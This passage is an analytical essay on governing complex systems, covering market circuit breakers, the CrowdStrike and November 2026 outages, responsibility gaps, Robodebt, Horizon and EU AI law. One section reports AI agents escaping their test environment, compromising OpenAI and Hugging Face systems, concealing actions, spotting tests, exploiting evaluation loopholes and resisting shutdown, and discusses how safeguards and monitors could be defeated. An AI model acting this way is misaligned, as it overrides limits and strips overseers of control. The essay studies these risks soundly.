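In China, a 5% fall paused trading and a 7% fall ended it for the day. As prices neared the 5% limit, investors had a reason to sell before trading paused, which pushed prices down further. Economists call this the magnet effect. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening.

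A working group of American exchanges and trading firms studied the trading halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had worked as intended. But its members had helped design the system, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The halts are meant to give people time to think, not to keep prices up, so it doesn't count as a failure that shares ended three of the four days below the level that had triggered the halt.

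Limits can restrain a very fast market, but people respond to the limits as well as to the market. The Chinese thresholds were too close together, and the American trading pauses of 2015 were applied to connected securities as if they were separate.

### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent an update to Windows machines around the world. The update relied on 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, the whole computer crashed, because the software ran in the core of Windows.

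CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, by Microsoft's estimate. Those affected included hospitals, banks and airlines, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Many of the computers could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Perrow's theory fits this case less well. The coupling was extremely tight, since customers around the world received the same file within minutes, but the fault was a simple mismatch. Ordinary precautions would have caught or contained it, such as testing the file on real machines and sending it to a small group of customers first. CrowdStrike promised to do both after the failure.

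The failure also shows that withdrawing a command does not undo its effects. The company could withdraw the file everywhere at once, but that could not restart the computers that had already crashed. If the benefits office corrects its software at noon, it still has to find and pay each household whose payment it stopped that morning.

Computers running macOS or Linux kept working because the faulty file was only for Windows. An organisation that uses several operating systems has more to maintain and more kinds of faults to deal with, but one update is less likely to disable all its computers.

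### The outages of November 2026

Between 13 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a common cause. According to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), officials and experts thought the outages were unrelated, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" of a connection. Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026) reports that the outage tracker Downdetector logged 6.4 million complaints in the United States in a week, but that its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend.

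The most serious failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attributed it to a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). A contractor said incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages (AP, *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop*, 2026). The installation was in rural Arkansas, and the disruption led airlines to cancel about 16,000 flights (AFP, *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to a standstill*). The Washington Post counted more than 18,000 cancellations from Friday to Sunday.

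Two local faults combined to stop a national system, which is the kind of accident Perrow described. But the ground stop also successfully limited the danger, because the FAA kept more planes from taking off after air traffic centres lost radar and radio links. Officials at first blamed the replacement of old copper wire, and the FAA's head explained the cause to Congress more than two weeks after the ground stop. As in Ashby's table, one response covered many possible faults, though it severely disrupted people's travel.

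Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report the other organisations' explanations. Microsoft had a failure during a server upgrade and found a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer. Apple blamed an internal update. The NSA said its network went down during routine maintenance, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked this to urgent repairs of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. JPMorgan Chase found a software bug. United and Marriott gave few details.

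In at least four of the seven cases, the trouble followed a change that the operators or their contractors had made to their own system. This doesn't amount to a common cause, but several of the organisations may have been under similar pressure to repair security flaws before attackers use them, as AI tools have been finding flaws very quickly. Senator Mark Warner told The Washington Post that this strains systems "that weren't built to handle that pace of change". But Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and nobody has shown that the FAA's router had anything to do with security repairs.

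The pressure to install updates quickly makes the lesson of CrowdStrike harder to apply. An organisation with 10,000 computers can install an update on 100 of them and wait a day. If the update is faulty, it loses 100 machines instead of 10,000. But if the update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about, the other 9,900 stay exposed for that day. No rule about speed is right for every update, so someone has to compare the two risks each time.

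### Do AI agents change the answer?

Unlike a faulty update, some AI agents have done something close to looking for a way around the people trying to stop them. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the limits of their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly.

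The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping these agents does not show that people can stop more capable ones.

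In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that this makes a company's failure look like a mystery about machines. In their view, the system did what it was built to do. People gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They would rely on corporate liability, and they warn against reading human motives into the text that agents produce.

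The two sides agree that the security was poor but disagree about whether good security would be enough next time, and one incident can't settle that. In Scientific American, an expert named Saxe said that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR, the evaluator OpenAI engaged to review the agents' behaviour, agreed only to answer specific questions, not to find the root cause. Tucker and colleagues are right that a company can be at fault whatever its agents are like. Liability gives a company a reason to contain its agents, but the company would still have to work out how to do it.

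Ashby's game helps to explain what is new about overseeing agents. In the game, R sees D's move before replying. If an agent's conduct is hidden or hard to recognise, the overseer has to reply without knowing the move, and may do far worse than the law's minimum. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. By contrast, CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong, because their screens went blue. Agents can also respond to a repair, unlike a fault in a router. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI rebuilt an affected service, the agents found a replacement within days of the tests restarting.

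Testing agents before release is also becoming less informative. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An agent that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently in a payment system. Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two sources are not fully independent.

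Such incidents seem to be rare. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. That is about one in 35,000. But at that rate, a company that ran a million similar tests would expect about 28 such incidents, and Anthropic could count only those it recognised. Agents that share a model may also share its faults, so many could fail at the same time.

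Circuit breakers are an obvious model for limiting agents, although Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that their analogies from other fields are not evidence that the same arrangements will work for AI. An exchange has a price to measure and a single place through which all trades pass. A company that uses agents would have to create equivalents of both. It could send every payment and login through one gateway, and halt all its agents when spending or failed logins exceed a set level. The company would have to prevent the agents from tampering with the gateway, and harm that did not raise spending or failed logins would not trigger a halt.

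### Is control of far more capable AI impossible in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody will be able to fully control an AI much more intelligent than people. He illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control, it decides what is best for the passenger without waiting for orders. The more sensible the car becomes, the more it relies on its own judgement rather than the passenger's. He adds that perfect obedience is logically impossible because a machine ordered to "Disobey!" can neither follow the order nor refuse it consistently.

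Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues give a mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually halt. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone had a perfect checker, which could tell whether any given program would ever harm people.
2. Take any program P and write a new one that first runs P and then, if P halts, does something harmful.
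3. The new program is harmful exactly when P halts, assuming that running P does no harm by itself.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether P halts, for every P.
5. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It concerns a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A checker could instead approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. Engineers already write some aircraft software in restricted ways so that they can prove properties of it. A timer can also cut off any program after an hour, without any need to predict whether the program would have halted.

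In practice, today's most capable AI systems are not designed to make proofs about their behavior easy, and nobody has a precise definition of harm, so a cautious checker might have to reject all of them. Yampolskiy's argument is also strong against the possibility of fully controlling AI but weaker against the possibility of limiting it. A passenger who cannot predict where the car will go may still be able to cut its power, as long as the car can't prevent it.

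The main dispute is whether people could keep a far more capable system within limits. Pessimists argue that the AI needs to find only one gap that people failed to close in advance. Others reply that limits can be engineered, because a barrier doesn't have to be as clever as what it holds, just as a tortoise's shell can stop a cleverer fox. But a useful AI has to receive information and affect the world, and every channel for doing so is a gap in the barrier. Removing all of these channels would make the AI much easier to contain, but it would then be of little use.

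Engineers are working on the channels. The research agenda in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes monitoring and intervention, the control of highly capable systems, and incident response. In *AI Control* (2024), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 try to slip hidden flaws into computer programs. A weaker but more trusted model screened its work, and people checked a limited number of suspicious cases. This was considerably safer than simpler methods, which shows that a weaker system can help limit a stronger one. But the gap in ability between those two models was small compared with the one that worries Yampolskiy.

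The UN panel also looks to layered safeguards, as in aviation, though one of its members, Qinghua Lu, says existing practices may not be enough for more capable agents. Suppose three safeguards each miss one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 1% of harmful actions defeat all three for the same reason, about 11 in 1,000 get through. An agent that can learn how the safeguards work might look for those actions. A fourth safeguard would then add little protection unless it worked differently from the others, as a physical switch would.

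According to Rudaw, the panel's earlier preliminary report found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that control will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand and stop it. Existing safeguards may still be adequate if this gap is widening, though even a stable gap may already be too large. There is no agreed way to measure either side of the gap, so people have to judge each system by what it is allowed to do and whether anyone has tested stopping it.

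Perrow thought that people should give up some systems, including nuclear power, because their accidents were inevitable and potentially catastrophic. Many engineers disagreed about nuclear power. A government unsure whether he was right could still apply a milder version of his advice to AI. It could keep an AI agent off payment networks and power grids until an independent tester has stopped the agent in a realistic trial and the service has kept running without it.

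## Can anyone be held accountable without control?

An AI agent could pass every test of stopping it and still empty someone's bank account a year later, in a way nobody expected. The account holder would want to know who was to blame. According to one argument, the answer is nobody:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they controlled.
2. Nobody controls the particular outcomes of a complex system.
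3. It is therefore unfair to blame anybody for those outcomes.

This is awkward for supporters of governability because they already accept something close to the second premise. If the argument works, they have to give up blame as well as mastery.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the argument its best-known form. It starts with ordinary machines, whose behavior is described in the manufacturer's manual. The description gives the operator control over the machine and therefore responsibility for it. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

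A machine that learns does not fit this arrangement, because its behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Nobody gave the lift a bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings. Machines that learn by trial and error while in use will inevitably make mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

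The second premise is true of particular outcomes, but people can control other things, such as how often a system makes each kind of mistake. Another of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and took less care to avoid false alarms. They can't know which healthy patients will get a false alarm, but they decided which kind of mistake would be more common. Suppose the benefits director launches software that stops 1,000 payments a day and was wrong about one stop in ten in testing. By launching it, she chooses to let about 100 households a day wrongly lose their money, even though she doesn't choose which ones.

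The first premise is also too simple, because people can be to blame for an earlier decision, as the drunk driver is in the argument for tracing. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

A smaller gap remains for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, from a system that people tested, limited and watched with proper care. Matthias points out that society already deals with such accidents. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and everyone shares the cost. That is enough for a lost vehicle, but a family that loses its home in a comparable accident needs money, even if nobody can be blamed.

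Santoni de Sio later argued, with Giulio Mecacci, that there are four responsibility gaps, because people want several different things when they ask who is responsible:

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A careful team launches software with a fault that no test would have revealed |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | A caseworker cannot tell a claimant why she confirmed the stop |
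| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | The director cannot tell the council why stops have doubled in one district |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and are able to do it | Engineers and caseworkers each assume that the others check shared tenancies |

Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability. The director can address the other gaps even if nobody is to blame for a particular stop, and she can also leave them open when somebody clearly is.

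Responsibility gaps matter for power as well as fairness. Maas (2022) argues in *Machine learning and power relations* that such a gap can leave a system's developers and users with unchecked power over the people it affects, even if each of them has only a tiny influence. The people who built or bought the system are therefore often the ones who benefit from the gap.

### The moral crumple zone

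After an accident, the public usually finds someone to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that measurement, so it handed control to the pilots, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. One of the junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled back on the stick to climb, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down,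 but he kept pulling back.

The design made the mistake harder to correct. The two pilots could not feel each other's movements through their sticks, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but each time a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

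French investigators listed several causes, including training, communication, feedback from the plane's systems and the pilots' responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. According to Elish, Airbus already knew that the tubes could freeze and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. The certification standard also tended to place blame on pilots. An autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so an accident caused by the handover could only be the pilot's fault.

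Elish does not claim that the pilots did everything right, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her evidence comes from a few accidents and the news coverage of them, so it cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed. She also describes a case in which operators were not unfairly blamed, that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public did not hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the problem to the software. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows much about the causes.

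Courts can disagree about whether companies are accountable for the same crash. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash because it found some errors of imprudence but no certain causal link, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies, although neither was at the controls in the last four minutes of the flight. It ruled that they were "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus plans to appeal, so the judgment may not be final. The conviction came almost 17 years after the crash, and the maximum fine of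 €225,000 is less than €1,000 for each person who died.

Only the safety driver was held criminally responsible for the Uber self-driving car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Within days, the local police chief suspected that the company would not be at fault. Federal investigators later found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off, but prosecutors still declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

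### Accountability to a forum

Blame is only one possible result of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens divides accountability into information, debate and judgment. He calls the body that passes judgment a forum, which could be a court, a parliament or an auditor.

Suppose the council is the forum for the benefits office. The director first provides information, such as how many payments the software stopped and how many stops were wrong. In the debate, councillors ask why she bought the software, what testers found, and why she kept using it after complaints about shared tenancies. Then the council judges her answers. It might approve of what she did, order repayments, lower the cap on stops or dismiss her. She can answer these questions without knowing why the software stopped a particular payment.

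An organisation has to answer through people, and in a large one many people each do a small part of the work. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this "problem of many hands". It can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everyone, hold all the members answerable together, or judge each member by what they personally did. All of these have drawbacks. If a court fines the benefits office, taxpayers pay. If the council dismisses the director, the engineer who knew about the fault and kept quiet may stay in their job. A forum can combine these approaches, for instance by making the office repay claimants and questioning the engineer separately.

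This kind of accountability still requires some control. A caseworker who cannot change the software or refuse to use it can explain what she did, but punishing her will not improve the next decision. Whoever is held accountable must have been able to decide something that mattered, such as whether to adopt the system, how to limit it, or how to respond when it failed.

### Strict liability and the duties of a role

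The law has long had ways to make people pay for harm they did not control. Under strict liability, a person who was not careless may still have to compensate a victim. In English law, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does if it escapes, however strong the cage was. The keeper chose to have a tiger, is best placed to contain it, and can buy insurance. Matthias's smaller gap does not prevent strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone deserves blame.

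Strict liability can also prevent harm. Suppose the benefits office makes 100 wrongful stops a day and each does £500 of damage, or £50,000 in total. A second check would cost £20,000 a day and prevent half of these stops. If the office has to compensate claimants, the check saves it £25,000 a day, which is £5,000 more than the check costs. Without liability, the office has no financial reason to pay for it. This incentive works even if nobody can predict which stops will be wrong, but it is weaker for a public office than for a company because the compensation comes from taxpayers and not from the officials who made the decision.

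Under European product liability law, the victim usually still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, which is difficult with opaque software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. But it covers damage such as injury, destroyed property and lost data, so it would not help a claimant whose only loss was a month's income.

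A duty can also come with a role. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a sea captain, who is responsible for the ship's safety because that is his job. If the ship runs aground while he is asleep, a court can ask whether he posted a proper watch, not just whether he was steering. The benefits director could have similar duties to test the software, read what tribunals decide and suspend the system after serious warnings. She can fail in these duties even if she never sees an individual case.

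Roles can also create moral crumple zones. Elish quotes a US federal regulation under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and has final authority over it, although software now does most of the flying. Such a duty is fair only if the role comes with the time, information and authority to carry it out.

### Three public failures

Official inquiries have examined three cases in which governments or public companies used digital systems to accuse large numbers of people wrongly.

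Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for benefit recipients who had understated their earnings. It divided a person's annual income equally between 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would have assumed that she earned A$500 every fortnight, so she would have appeared to have hidden A$6,500. Unless she could produce old payslips, the government would have demanded money back. From 2015 to 2019 it claimed about A$1.7 billion in this way from more than 430,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission on the scheme, called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

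In the Netherlands, parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not account for a small part of the cost, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who checked them were not told why the model had classified someone as a risk. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government.

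The UK Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches from 1999. If Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. In 2019 a group of 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling that bugs in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, who leads the public inquiry, wrote in its first report in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

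| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Ministers, tax officials, parliament and the courts | Ministers and senior officials in two departments | Post Office managers, who could have stopped prosecuting, and the government that owned the company |
| Who knew | A tax authority lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned in 2017 that it was acting unlawfully | Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law | Fujitsu staff knew of bugs, and in 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its expert witness had not disclosed them |
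| Who bore the blame at first | Parents, as suspected fraudsters | Benefit recipients, as debtors | Subpostmasters, as thieves |
| What happened to those in charge | The cabinet resigned in 2021, but the same prime minister returned. Prosecutors brought no case | In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 officials had broken its code of conduct | The former chief executive lost her royal honour, and police opened an investigation |
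| Redress | At least €30,000 for each parent recognised as a victim | Refunds and cancelled debts, A$112 million in compensation, and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 | More than £1 billion by mid-2025, and a 2024 law that overturned hundreds of convictions |
| Start of 2026 | Redress unfinished | Anti-corruption investigation still open | Redress unfinished, and police expected no trials before 2027 |

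In these cases, the blame fell first on the people the systems had harmed. The subpostmasters also operated Horizon, so they closely fit Elish's description. The Dutch parents and Australian benefit recipients did not operate the systems, which suggests that a moral crumple zone can extend to the public.

The failures lasted so long even though officials had enough control to end them. Anyone could understand Robodebt's averaging rule, and ministers could have withdrawn it at any time. The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting people without finding a single bug. Officials needed a reason to act on the warnings in the table, and someone outside the organisation could have given them one.

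People did contest the decisions, but with little effect on the rules. In 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, began to overturn Robodebt claims because averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings and kept using the method on everyone else. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. Dutch parents appealed too, but the highest administrative court supported the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

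Control would still have helped. Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated an income mismatch before the government claimed a debt, and keeping that step would have prevented many false claims. Better accounting software would have produced fewer false shortfalls. But the lack of contestation looks more important, because the people who had control used it to keep the systems running. These cases do not prove that contestation usually works, because a scheme stopped by an early appeal would not have led to a royal commission.

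These cases are also weak tests of Matthias's problem. Robodebt and Horizon did not learn. The Dutch model did, but officials set the repayment rules. A better test would be a system that behaves in ways its developers did not choose.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's AI safety law did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The suit relies on much more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

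Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company says it learned of the attack from the victim. California Attorney General Bonta treats this as part of the offence, though it might count in OpenAI's favour if blame depends on control. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known types of weakness and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

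OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Other laboratories' recognition of the problem is relevant to which precautions were reasonable, but it could also be evidence that the danger was well known. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, including the claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents will matter, because any that happened after the attack would show little about what the company could have foreseen in July.

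Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has also barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which leaves room for the smaller gap, in which nobody could have known what the system would do. Because the section refers to harm to the plaintiff, a court may have to decide whether it applies when the state sues on behalf of the public.

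Public nuisance law may suit the case better. In 2006 a California appeals court considered whether manufacturers of lead paint could be liable for paint in buildings they did not own. It held that liability depends on whether a defendant helped to create the nuisance, not on whether it controls the property. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI agents, California would have to show that OpenAI's conduct helped to create the danger, but would not have to show that the company could direct what each agent did.

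If the court finds that the attack was foreseeable, the case will fit the ordinary idea that people answer for their earlier decisions. If it finds that OpenAI took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the attack, the suit will probably fail, and only strict liability would make the company pay. Some officials already want to go further. Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, includes a strict liability claim and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI. Liability for users needs particular care, because a small business that rents an agent cannot inspect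 or retrain the model and could easily become the next crumple zone.

### Can audits and records replace accountability?

Most proposals for accountability require records, because a forum cannot judge conduct it knows nothing about. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, objects that organisations are getting better at keeping records but worse at answering for what they do. He distinguishes auditability from accountability. A decision is auditable if someone can reconstruct it and check that staff followed the procedure. Accountability requires people who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences.

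Heilbrunn gives the example of a company that rejects a job applicant with the help of AI. A data scientist built the model, personnel staff chose the variables, a recruiter interpreted the recommendation, a manager approved it, and a compliance officer confirmed that everyone had followed the rules. Each can explain one step, and the company has a complete record of every step, but nobody can answer for the decision as a whole. He thinks that people in such organisations stop asking whether a decision is right and ask only whether they followed the procedure.

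Heilbrunn's paper is an unrefereed draft with hypothetical examples and no measurements, so it does not establish that accountability is shrinking. His requirement that people understand the decisions they answer for is also demanding. On Bovens's account, the applicant needs only someone who must respond to her complaint and a body that can overrule the company. But Robodebt supports part of Heilbrunn's objection. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, officials did not give him the full history of the legal advice against it. His report recommended improvements without finding the scheme unlawful. The government then cited it in the scheme's defence, and officials could point to an independent inquiry whenever anyone complained. The department also paid the consulting firm PwC for a review but never received a final report.

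In the Horizon cases, the same kinds of records were used both for and against the subpostmasters. For years the Post Office used Horizon's figures to convict them. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing. Once the log was disclosed in the High Court case, the subpostmasters' expert used it to show that bugs had affected branch accounts. The log helped the subpostmasters only when people outside the two companies could read it and put it before a judge.

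## Which institutions make a system governable?

Fujitsu's staff could see Horizon's bugs, but the Post Office decided whether to stop prosecuting subpostmasters. Any arrangement for keeping a system governable therefore raises four questions: who can see what the system does, who can stop it, which of the people it affects can contest it, and who checks the people overseeing it.

### What EU law asks of an individual overseer

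The EU's AI Act relies heavily on individual overseers for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

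- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for police and border officials.

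These duties fall mainly on the supplier. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could give the benefits office everything on the list, and the office's four caseworkers could still have 250 cases a day.

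Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment relied on a biased AI despite a warning.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design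 changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that bought its software in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

Even then, the Act will not cover software that only follows rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes such software. Robodebt's averaging rule and the Horizon accounting system would probably have fallen outside Article 14.

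The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to simple software as well as AI. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

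When an organisation relies on consent or a contract to make an automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR requires it to at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, and leaves the authorising law to provide suitable safeguards. A benefits office will usually rely on such a law, so someone whose benefits have stopped may have less clear rights under Article 22 than a bank customer.

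Green objected that a token human signature is enough to escape this kind of law. The EU's Court of Justice has since made that harder. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a loan. By the same reasoning, the benefits software's flags might count as decisions if caseworkers confirm almost all of them. But a claimant would have to show how often caseworkers confirm the flags, and the office holds those figures.

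The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. A draft from the Council, which represents member states, seemed to drop this change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but still has to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament.

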